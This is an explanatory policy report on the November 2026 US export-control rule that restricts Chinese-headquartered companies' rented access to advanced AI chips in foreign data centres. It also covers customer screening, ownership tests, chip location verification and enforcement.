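Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap by amending the law that authorises the EAR, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list, so BIS could regulate a foreign customer's use of a controlled item over a network even if the item never moved. The act would not itself ban any cloud service, and BIS would still have to write rules stating which items, customers and uses needed a licence.

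The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the full Senate has not passed it. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 and lapsed without a Senate vote. The current bill will lapse too if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

BIS therefore issued the November 2026 rule without the new power, using its existing authority over chips to control what data centres do with them.

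### The conditions in section 744.24

The rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under it, a supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer an item if four conditions are met:

1. **Item:** The item is an advanced chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology. The section covers entries 3A090 and 4A090 and the ".z" versions of other entries, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
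2. **Customer:** The item is for a data centre that will provide computing power to or for a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.
3. **Amount:** The computing power exceeds 12 million TPP in total.
4. **Knowledge:** The supplier knows all this at the time of the transaction.

The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, and they can apply to a data centre in any foreign country. A data centre in Norway is covered if it serves a large enough customer headquartered in Shenzhen. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restrictions much more narrowly, as covering data centres in the embargoed countries themselves.

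The licence requirement applies even if the customer has no contract with the data centre, because the section covers "direct or indirect" access. When a Singaporean reseller rents 2,000 H100s in Norway and sublets them to the Shenzhen company, the supplier needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement. The words "to or for" appear to cover a contractor that trains a model for the Shenzhen company and hands over only the result.

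The rule uses the EAR's usual broad definition of "knowledge". A server manufacturer does not necessarily break the rule by selling to a new data centre company with no visible customers and a Chinese-speaking sales team. Its legal risk depends on what it learned, or avoided learning, before shipping. Suppliers and operators therefore have to check their customers' customers.

The lack of a de minimis exemption affects foreign-made products that contain American chips. Suppose a German company builds a $50 million data centre in a shipping container, with $8 million of advanced chips made in the United States. The American share is 16%, below the 25% limit of the de minimis rule, so the finished product would normally be outside the EAR. But under section 744.24, the chips stay controlled even inside the container. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

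### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the chip model. The speeds below are in trillions of operations a second and come from Nvidia's data sheets, without the doubling for sparse data.

| Chip | Speed that determines its TPP | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | about 15,800 | about 758 |
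| B200, in an eight-chip server | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | about 333 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | 2,500 at 16 bits | 40,000 | 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra chip in a GB300 rack | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

At the B200's 36,000 TPP per chip, the 2,304 chips in INF Tech's reported cluster would have a combined TPP of about 83 million, seven times the threshold. The reported racks hold the slightly faster GB200 version, which would raise the total to about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold.

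The last row of the table shows a side effect of using TPP. The Blackwell Ultra chip is faster than the chip in the row above at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models, but no faster at 16-bit arithmetic. Because TPP takes the highest score, a customer that trains its models in 16-bit arithmetic gets no extra speed from the newer chips but reaches the limit with a third fewer of them than of the older ones.

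The threshold is less than half of what a company in a middle-group country could have bought each year outside its country's allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule. It is also small compared with the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that leading developers use.

### What a cluster below the threshold could train

A customer can still do useful work with 758 H100s. In a long training run, a chip typically reaches about 40% of its peak speed, since it spends part of the time waiting for data. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the cluster could perform

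758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ operations

Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, one of the best openly available models of 2023, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The cluster could train a model of that size in a little over a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, also from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same cluster more than two years.

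Chinese developers have since learned to get more from their hardware. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same speed in the formats used for AI. A cluster of 758 chips running continuously could repeat the work in just over five months. The rule limits how much computing power a customer has at any one time but not how long the customer can use it, so a customer willing to wait could train a model like V3 without its supplier needing a licence.

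The limit does even less to restrict additional training of an existing model. DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s to turn V3 into R1, the reasoning model that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. The cluster of 758 could do that in eight days. Developers have since put much more computing power into this stage, so R1 is a poor guide to how much a leading model needs in late 2026. But a Chinese company can start from an open model that someone else has trained and make many improvements to it on a cluster below the threshold.

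The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule covers computing power at a level suitable for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold fits that aim fairly well for models trained from scratch. A higher limit would have allowed a V3-class run in a month or two, while a much lower one would have covered many universities and small companies with no prospect of building such a model.

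### Linked data centres and several customers

The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they operate as a whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between two such sites. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Oslo and 500 in Stockholm, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP. Together they provide 15.8 million, so the supplier needs a licence if the sites are linked.

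Almost every data centre is connected to the internet, and large cloud companies routinely let customers move work between sites. It is not obvious how much sharing makes two sites "linked". Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. It expects the method for adding up computing power across sites to be one of the main subjects of public comments.

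Operators also need to know whether to combine their customers' computing power when applying the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "companies" headquartered in the embargoed countries and in another to access for "an entity". If a data centre has four unrelated Chinese customers with 5 million TPP each, none exceeds the limit alone, but together they use 20 million. The word "aggregate" and Morrison Foerster's account both suggest that the total counts, and a careful operator would assume so.

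A customer can still split its work between separate operators. If eight unconnected companies each hosted four of INF Tech's 32 racks, each site would have about 11.5 million TPP. This would be inconvenient for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and links between distant sites are slow. It would matter much less for running finished models or testing many small ones. The operators might not know about one another, in which case none would have the knowledge that triggers the rule.

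### When a data centre changes its customers

Cloud contracts are often shorter than the life of a chip. A control that depended only on what the supplier knew at the time of sale would be easy to avoid, because an operator could buy the chips first and find Chinese customers later.

Section 744.24 also applies to changes of use after delivery. Suppose a company in Chile buys 1,000 H100s in 2027 and rents them all to a German carmaker. The supplier does not need a licence. In 2028 the carmaker leaves, and a robotics company from Shenzhen wants to rent the whole cluster, which has about 15.8 million TPP. The Chilean company needs a licence before it can rent the cluster to the Shenzhen company. It would not need one if the Shenzhen company wanted only 700 chips, with about 11.1 million TPP.

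According to Morrison Foerster, the duty to get a licence applies to whoever has the chips, including someone who had no part in the original transaction. If a bank seized the Chilean company's servers over an unpaid loan and rented them to the Shenzhen company, the bank would need the licence.

### Recommender systems and case-by-case review

The exception for commercial recommender systems mainly helps Chinese shopping and social media companies with many users abroad. ByteDance, for example, can rent any number of chips in Norway to choose videos for European TikTok users, and its supplier does not need a licence under section 744.24.

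The exception is hard to police because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. Some recommender systems also now use the same basic design as language models. To rely on the exception with confidence, an operator would need to know what its customers are running, but many cloud contracts promise customers that the operator will not monitor what they run.

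When renting computing power requires a licence, BIS reviews the application case by case. BIS is stricter about selling chips to the same customers, because the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register kept a presumption of denial for them. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Norway could therefore have a better chance of renting 1,000 H100s than of buying them.

There is a reasonable argument for this difference. Someone who has bought a chip can keep using it after breaking a promise, while a data centre operator can end a customer's access within minutes. The operator can also record how much computing power the customer used and when. Renting therefore gives BIS more control over future use than a sale does, but the operator cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied to China.

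BIS has published a list of conditions for H200 sales to China, but not for these licences. Applicants do not yet know whether officials will give most weight to the customer's identity, the amount of computing power or the type of model. Until the first decisions are made, "case-by-case" could mean anything from routine approval with reporting duties to refusal in nearly every case.

### The deadline for existing services

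Data centres that already served Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires them to have the licence by then, not just to have applied. BIS's normal timetable allows up to 90 days for a decision, and complicated cases can take longer because time spent waiting for information does not count towards the 90 days, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

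Hardware already on its way when the rule took effect has a separate grace period of 30 days, subject to conditions.

An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a company that needs spare parts, software updates and new chips every two or three years, but much weaker for one that has all the hardware it wants or plans to close the site when the current contract ends.

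### Can BIS regulate a cloud service?

The 2018 act gives BIS power over "items", meaning goods, software and technology, and over certain activities of Americans, such as helping a foreign nuclear weapons programme. It gives BIS no general power over services provided by foreign companies. The objection to the November rule is that renting out computing power is a service, so BIS needs the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law before it can require a licence.

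The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoids much of this objection by requiring a licence for the chip. The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to restrict items because of who will use them or for what purpose, and BIS has done so for decades, including in its October 2022 rule on Chinese supercomputers. A supplier that sends 10,000 chips to Norway, knowing they will serve a Shenzhen company, is plainly exporting or reexporting an item. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the ban on selling such chips to companies headquartered in China.

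The argument is weaker when a data centre changes its customers. BIS can say that the Chilean company makes an in-country transfer when it replaces the German carmaker with the Shenzhen company, because the end use or end user changes. The Chilean company could reply that it is the user of the chips and still uses them to provide cloud services, as it did before. The 2009 opinion supports this reply, because in it BIS distinguished between using a computer and receiving one.

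BIS's claim to authority is weakest over a data centre that keeps the same chips and the same Chinese customer, because the operator ships nothing. This may be why BIS uses the rule to threaten the operator with the loss of future supplies, which BIS controls whether or not it has any authority over the existing service.

The House's vote to give BIS this power lends some support to the objection, since it suggests that BIS did not already have it. The vote is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt, and a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the meaning of the 2018 act. Wiley judges that the rule does not entirely overturn the earlier opinions but "materially narrows" the freedom they gave.

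A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual law on making and challenging federal rules. As Johnson notes, the Commerce Department cited the act to issue the rule without first giving notice or inviting comments. The same exemption limits lawsuits against the finished rule. A company could still argue, most likely after a penalty, that BIS had exceeded its legal powers. But few data centre operators would want to fight the agency that decides whether they can buy chips.

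In practice, this gives BIS strong control over any operator that wants to keep growing. The Remote Access Security Act would give the rule a firmer legal basis where no chip is transferred, and would let BIS regulate access directly, without having to find a shipment or transfer that it could make subject to a licence.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese-headquartered companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable" and says operators should now assess enforcement risk, among other matters.

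Operators would understandably object to any suggestion that their earlier contracts were unlawful. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power was outside the EAR. When it explained the November rule, it described the control on data centres as new, and a new requirement normally applies only from the day it takes effect. Companies such as Indosat could say that they followed the rules as BIS had explained them.

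BIS also has arguments for requiring a licence in some cases. Its May 2025 warning covered cloud companies that trained models for Chinese military intelligence. A contract could also have been a disguised sale, for example if the Chinese customer paid for the servers, chose the site and controlled the machines while a local company held them in name only. The headquarters test would then have required a licence for the original shipment. Neither argument would apply to an ordinary commercial rental.

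The EAR forbid anyone to use, service, finance or resell an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If the original shipment to a data centre was illegal, the centre's maintenance contractor and bank could also be breaking the rules. BIS's guidance of May 2026 gave otherwise compliant operators only temporary protection.

### What the rule leaves out

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States. Moving a chip from a warehouse in California to a site in Texas is not an export, and shipping a server from Taiwan to Texas is not a reexport. A Shenzhen company can therefore rent 10,000 chips in Texas without anyone needing a licence under this section, although renting 1,000 in Norway would require one.

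Data centres in Texas are less worrying in some ways. American investigators can get an operator's records with a court order, and the government can stop the service more easily if it finds military use. American companies also earn the revenue. But if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models, a model trained in Texas is just as useful to them. This is probably the largest gap in the rule as written. How much it matters in practice depends on how many American cloud companies will accept these developers as customers, given the political risk.

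The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, since a chip in Texas is under US jurisdiction and the bill covers access to it. BIS could also use the bill to control small rentals, or to limit chip-hours instead of the computing power rented at any one time.

The rule also covers computing power, not the models that run on it. A customer that pays to send questions to a finished model does not control any chips or choose what they calculate. The service does use computing power, so someone could argue that a very large contract gives "indirect" access to it. But the rule's stated concern is Chinese companies training and running their own models. Several American AI companies refuse Chinese customers under their own policies. A Chinese company that does get access to a model can use the answers to write software or to train its own models.

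### Who wrote the rule

BIS normally writes the first draft of a chip rule, and the State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council then comment on it. TechSpot reports that this order was reversed for the November rule, and that the press release credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

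Chris McGuire, a senior fellow there and a former State Department official, took the wording as evidence that the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to act. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar account a few days before the release, saying that Commerce had obstructed months of efforts by the Treasury and others to act on Megaspeed and chip exports.

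Both men had taken a side in the argument. Shortly before publication, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finalising the rule and that this could help the department answer its critics. The accounts differ somewhat, but they are compatible if Commerce delayed for a long time and then completed a text that others had mostly written. The press release establishes who wrote the text, but not why BIS chose to disclose this.

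US officials were investigating Megaspeed over its Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump to keep export controls loose, arguing that American companies had to compete abroad to hold back their Chinese rivals.

Supporters in Congress welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years and that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Nvidia's newest chips, but under the January policy exporters can apply to sell H200s to China itself, and 758 of them would reach the licensing threshold for rented computing power.

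One objection to the rule is the burden on data centre operators and suppliers, who face new duties in every country, an unclear method for calculating the threshold and a short deadline for existing customers. Huang's argument about competition also applies to renting, since a Chinese company that cannot rent Nvidia chips has more reason to use Huawei's. People who want tighter controls can object that the rule leaves American data centres open, allows a V3-class model to be trained in five months and promises case-by-case review for renting, although the policy for sales is to refuse licences.

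BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold or the exceptions afterwards. In the meantime, its licensing officers must apply a text written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Because applications are neither approved nor denied by default, the officers have wide discretion over how strict the control on renting will be.

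## How sellers and operators are meant to know who the customer is

BIS can review only the transactions someone brings to it. Chip sellers, server makers and data centre operators therefore have to identify restricted customers themselves, mostly from information the customers supply. A company that checks carefully and finds a problem may lose the sale.

### When a seller has to ask questions

Under the general "Know Your Customer" guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a seller can normally rely on what a customer tells it. It has to check only if the EAR expressly require this or if something about the deal looks wrong, which BIS calls a "red flag". A seller that sees a red flag must ask about it and then reconsider the transaction. If the answers explain the problem, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should withdraw or give BIS the facts, for example in a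 licence application.

Some red flags apply to any product, such as a customer offering cash for very expensive equipment or naming a freight company as the final destination. Others are meant to catch companies that come back under a new name. A seller should be suspicious if a new customer shares senior engineers with a company on the Entity List, or wants a product that the seller modified for a company now on the list.

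The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added eleven red flags for AI chips, including these:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or its orders rose sharply afterwards.
- The seller cannot find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers.
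- A cloud company cannot confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China.

A customer's founding date is a weak warning sign, because many genuine AI cloud companies started after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Its power supply is a better one, because a seller can check it against the order with simple arithmetic. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 200 servers need 2 megawatts before cooling. A customer with a 500-kilowatt supply can run at most 50 of them, so the seller should ask where the other 150 are going.

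BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run at least 10 megawatts of advanced servers, or about 5,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. But 200 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which need about 0.4 megawatts, are enough to reach the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A supplier that looked closely only at sites above 10 megawatts would miss many that reach that threshold.

The November rule also goes further than the general guidance, because a supplier of advanced chips can no longer safely wait for a red flag before asking who owns the buyer. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers, even through other companies.

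### What goes into the paperwork

In the May 2025 guidance, BIS advises sellers to tell potential customers that the chips are subject to the EAR and then to get a signed end-user certification. In it, the customer gives its line of business, the addresses for delivery and installation, and the headquarters of its ultimate parent. If another company will use the chips, the customer names that company and its parent too. The customer also states whether it will use the chips itself, stock them, resell them or rent them out.

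The data centre should separately confirm that the end user has permission to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS recommends that suppliers visit the site or pay an independent auditor to do so. A visit before delivery can show that the site has power and cooling, but not who will later log in to the servers.

After the sale, the seller depends largely on the contract. BIS suggests that customers promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same duties on to their own customers, known as a "flow-down". A cloud operator's contract might similarly forbid a tenant from subletting without consent, require it to report any change of owner, and let the operator suspend service if the tenant refuses to name its largest users. These terms give the operator the right to ask questions and to stop the service, but a tenant could still lie.

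In 2025, BIS suggested that cloud companies confirm that they were not providing advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The November rule also covers computing power for running models, so a cloud company that kept using the old wording could truthfully sign the 2025 statement while renting 1,000 H100s to a Shenzhen company that only runs finished models.

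### One order, three sellers

Suppose a two-year-old company in Osaka orders 200 eight-chip H100 servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer. Japan is not a destination that requires a licence. The buyer says it will rent the chips to Japanese game studios, but it actually plans to rent all 1,600, about 25 million TPP in total, to a developer in Shenzhen.

A careful seller asks for the buyer's ownership records, its electricity contract and the names of its main customers. The seller learns that a "consultant" in Shenzhen chose the hardware and is paying the deposit. The buyer calls this a private matter and refuses to explain. The seller then cancels the sale or applies for a licence, and either way it has not broken the rule.

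**A wilfully blind seller** tells its sales staff not to ask who will use the servers. BIS calls such a policy "self-blinding" and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. If one of the seller's engineers hears staff of the Shenzhen developer ask for the administrator passwords during a planning call, BIS can attribute that knowledge to the company even if nobody passes it on, so the managers' ignorance is a poor defence.

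**A deceived seller** makes the same checks as a careful one. The buyer produces convincing contracts with game studios, its registered owner is Japanese, and an auditor finds a suitable hall. If nothing in the deal suggests deception, the seller does not have the knowledge that section 744.24 requires. The Osaka company, not the seller, has broken the rule. But if the seller later learns the truth, it cannot keep servicing the machines, because the EAR forbid dealing with an item after learning of a violation.

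Some licence requirements depend only on the item and its destination, and BIS can impose a civil penalty for breaking one of these even if the seller made an honest mistake. Criminal cases require wilful conduct.

Most real disputes would fall between these examples, because knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability". The law firm Hughes Hubbard read BIS's statements of May 2025 as preparation for more enforcement on that basis. BIS also warned that month that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training certain AI models for Chinese customers, even if the company had not violated the EAR. A foreign operator can therefore lose access to American chips without BIS having to show what the operator knew.

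### Headquarters or ownership

Even an honest customer can be hard to classify. The parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou and Shenzhen, so a seller that checked only the place of registration would misclassify both. Companies can also move their headquarters, as Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, did in 2025 when it moved from China to Singapore.

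The headquarters test depends on where the corporate group's ultimate parent is headquartered and applies whether or not BIS has listed any company in the group. The affiliates rule of September 2025, by contrast, would extend the restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies in which those parties together own at least 50%. The relevant lists are the Entity List, the Military End-User List (foreign companies that BIS links to certain armed forces) and parts of the Treasury's sanctions list.

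Kharon, which sells ownership screening, explains that the calculation starts again at each level. A company that reaches 50% restricted ownership counts as fully restricted in the calculation for its subsidiaries. The calculation considers only ownership, not control.

Suppose the Osaka company belongs to a holding company in Singapore, with these owners:

- **The holding company:** Three Chinese companies on the Entity List own 20%, 15% and 15%. A Singaporean family firm owns the other 50% and appoints most of the directors.
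- **The Osaka company:** The holding company owns 60%, and Japanese investors own 40%.

Under the headquarters test, the ultimate parent is presumably the family firm, because it controls the holding company. Since that firm is in Singapore, the Osaka company is not restricted. Under the affiliates rule, the listed owners' shares of the holding company add up to

20% + 15% + 15% = 50%

so the holding company is restricted. It owns more than half of the Osaka company, which is therefore restricted as well, although the listed companies' economic interest in it is only 50% × 60% = 30%. If one listed owner sold 1% of the holding company to the family firm, the total would fall to 49% and neither company would meet the test.

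If an unlisted Shanghai group owns the whole Osaka company instead, the headquarters test restricts the company and the affiliates rule does not. The headquarters test matters mainly for advanced chips and large amounts of rented computing power, whereas an Entity List restriction often covers every item subject to the EAR. If the affiliates rule did apply, the Osaka company might need a licence even for its chillers.

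The affiliates rule is suspended, so the versions of the FDP rule based on the Entity List do not yet reach these affiliates. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to 10 January 2027. Kharon reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. Whether the rule returns in January may depend more on those talks than on its value as a control.

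The suspension also covers a duty on sellers that know a foreign customer has a listed owner. They would have to find out the size of the owner's stake or, if they could not, get any licence that the owner's listing requires. At present, a listed minority owner is a reason to investigate, but an unknown percentage does not in itself create a licence requirement. Even now, using an affiliate as a front for its listed owner to arrange a forbidden sale would probably break the rules, according to BIS guidance that Kharon quotes.

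### What a cloud operator can see

A data centre operator has more information about its customers than a chip seller does, because it deals with them every day, but little of that information directly identifies the company behind an account.

| Information | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | The customer's name, address and declared owners | A front company can give accurate details about itself |
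| Payment | Which company and bank send the money | A reseller or foreign affiliate can pay |
| Network address | Where a connection appears to come from | A private network or a rented computer in another country can hide the origin |
| Chip-hours | How many chips the customer uses and for how long | The operator sees only its own chips |
| Workload pattern | Whether the chips are probably training a model or running one | Many lawful customers have the same pattern |
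| Content | The customer's code, data and models | Contracts, privacy law and encryption often keep the operator out |

Operators can infer workload patterns from power use and network traffic. When a customer trains a large model, many chips work in step and exchange data constantly, so their power use rises and falls together. A service that answers users' questions is usually busiest when those users are awake. That could help an operator in Norway notice a mainly Chinese audience, but it would not help much in Singapore or Malaysia, which share Beijing's time zone.

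How much an operator can see of a customer's work depends on the type of service. An operator that runs the software for a customer can keep detailed records, while one that rents out whole servers may know little beyond their power use and traffic. Recent Nvidia chips can also keep data encrypted in memory so that the operator cannot read it. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this feature, so its use is not suspicious in itself.

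A reseller is hard to identify from technical data alone, because many logins from different countries under one account might come from a reseller's customers or from the staff of an international company. The operator may have to ask for the reseller's customer list and check a sample of it. A refusal is useful information, but the operator still won't know who the users are.

A large order split between accounts is easier to detect if one operator holds them all. Suppose a Shenzhen developer uses three front companies to rent 300 H100s each from the same operator. Each account has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million, which is above the November threshold. The operator might notice that the accounts share a bank, run identical software and send each other large files. If each front company used a different operator, detecting the split would require the operators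 to share information or report it to the government.

Technical monitoring is better at showing how much computing power a customer uses than who the customer is, so it can support a good identity check but cannot replace one.

### Proposals to make cloud companies check identities

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks have long had to do. Rapa and Evans explain in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* that the proposal was meant to stop foreign actors from using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, and that it also covered foreign resellers. Export controls on chips were not its main purpose.

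The proposal would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and network addresses, and to identify the people who ultimately owned or controlled the customer. It would also have required them to report foreign customers that trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks.

The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 dealt with customer identification, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added the AI reports. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks. The department appears never to have finalised those checks, and in June 2026 members of Congress were still trying to introduce similar checks.

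John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, are leading a bill to help cloud companies notice and report suspicious behaviour, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). Moolenaar said the bill would require cloud platforms to verify their users' identities, while Gottheimer said it would give companies the "legal clarity" to report misuse.

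Unclear law can deter cloud companies from reporting suspicious customers. With some exceptions, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids cloud companies to voluntarily give the government a customer's files or account records. A company that suspected a Shenzhen developer of hiding behind a reseller might therefore risk a lawsuit if it reported what it had found. Legal protection for reporting would remove that risk, but it would not make companies look for restricted users.

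In its announcement, the House Select Committee on China gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples of cloud providers. If the bill applies to such companies, it might help with data centres in the United States, which section 744.24 does not cover. It would probably do less about Asian companies that own their servers and sell directly to Chinese customers. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

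### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification checks whether a chip is still in the country the seller sent it to. GPS signals are weak inside buildings and can be faked, so most proposals rely on measuring how quickly a chip answers a message.

A trusted computer with a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents its owner from preparing an answer in advance. The server measures the time for the whole trip, so

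maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

away. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a round trip through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in China. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is half as fast again, the limit would be only 750 kilometres.

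The chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. A second server in Kuala Lumpur could narrow this down. If it got an answer in 1 millisecond, the chip would be within 100 kilometres of that city.

Extra delay can make a chip look farther away but never closer. A smuggler cannot use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shanghai, because that computer does not have the chip's key and forwarding the message takes time. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the hardware. A slow answer proves little because the network may be busy, so the server would normally repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Places near a border are a bigger problem. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a useful test there would need a server very close to the data centre.

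Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that could show which country a chip was in, partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips and presented it mainly as a way for data centres to monitor their equipment. An honest operator could use the software to reassure a supplier, but a smuggler would not install it, since customers could choose whether to do so.

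### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location verification compulsory. An August version (House Rules Committee, 2025) would give the Commerce Department one year to require that covered chips have a mechanism for verifying their location before they are exported, reexported or transferred. The mechanism would have to use technology that was feasible when the act became law.

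That would not necessarily require timing tests. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text from July, also accepted regular site inspections. An American company that kept secure control of its chips could instead certify that it had accounted for all of them. Microsoft could probably have satisfied this draft with good records, while a small operator in Malaysia might have needed an auditor or timing software.

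The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion to restricted users and the Commerce Department to study additional security methods, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The reports may matter as much as the location checks, because a manufacturer often first learns of a problem from a repair request or a competitor's complaint.

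The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill, gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over alleged chip diversion to China, which gave the bill new urgency.

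In July, supporters of the location-check bill expected to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill, though much about the defence bill was still uncertain, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. Committee approval did not make location checks compulsory, and Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December.

### Privacy, security and cost

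Data centre operators may not want a manufacturer or a government to know where their chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that timing tests protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. A test need not reveal a customer's data or even an exact address, but frequent tests of every chip would show how much equipment an operator had and when it moved. The risk to privacy therefore depends largely on who keeps the records and for how long.

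The security objection is that any new function in a chip could give attackers a way in. Nvidia's chief security officer argued against built-in backdoors and "kill switches" in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. Supporters can reply that a chip can answer a timing test without accepting any commands, and that outside experts can inspect the software. This is a good answer to the fear of a kill switch, which is a separate function, but a less complete answer to the general security objection, because the software and the key could still have flaws and foreign buyers might not trust an American assurance.

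Manufacturers would have to develop the system and run landmark servers, and someone would have to investigate every chip that did not respond. Some secure data centres have no internet connection and would need inspections instead. The Action Fund argues that trade would make up for the cost of the checks. Without them, it says, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and allowing more exports with a high risk of diversion. This holds only if BIS approves more sales in return, which the bill's location requirement does not guarantee.

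Even a perfect location check would not identify a remote user. An H100 in Johor would return the same response in the same time whether its customer was in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. The check also would not detect the chip's sale to a Chinese-owned company in the same building. Location checks could make it harder to smuggle chips into China, but BIS would still depend on operators to find out who rents their computing power.

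## How violations are found and punished

BIS has few investigators for the number of transactions its rules cover, so many cases start with information from outside the agency. A competitor reports a suspicious order, a bank notices a payment from an unexpected country, or a company discloses its own mistake hoping for a smaller penalty.

### From a tip to a case

Exporters in the United States must file an electronic record of most valuable shipments, listing the buyer, the destination, and the value and type of the goods. Investigators can search these records for odd patterns, such as a new company sending expensive servers to a freight forwarder. When a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia, the FDP rule puts the shipment under US law, but nobody files a US record of it. Investigators have to use foreign customs data, commercial trade databases and the records of the companies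 involved.

Companies must keep their export records for five years. BIS can compel a company in the United States to hand them over. A foreign company can refuse, but it risks losing future supplies. American chip designers are therefore a useful source of information for BIS, since they often know where their chips went even if a server manufacturer made the sale.

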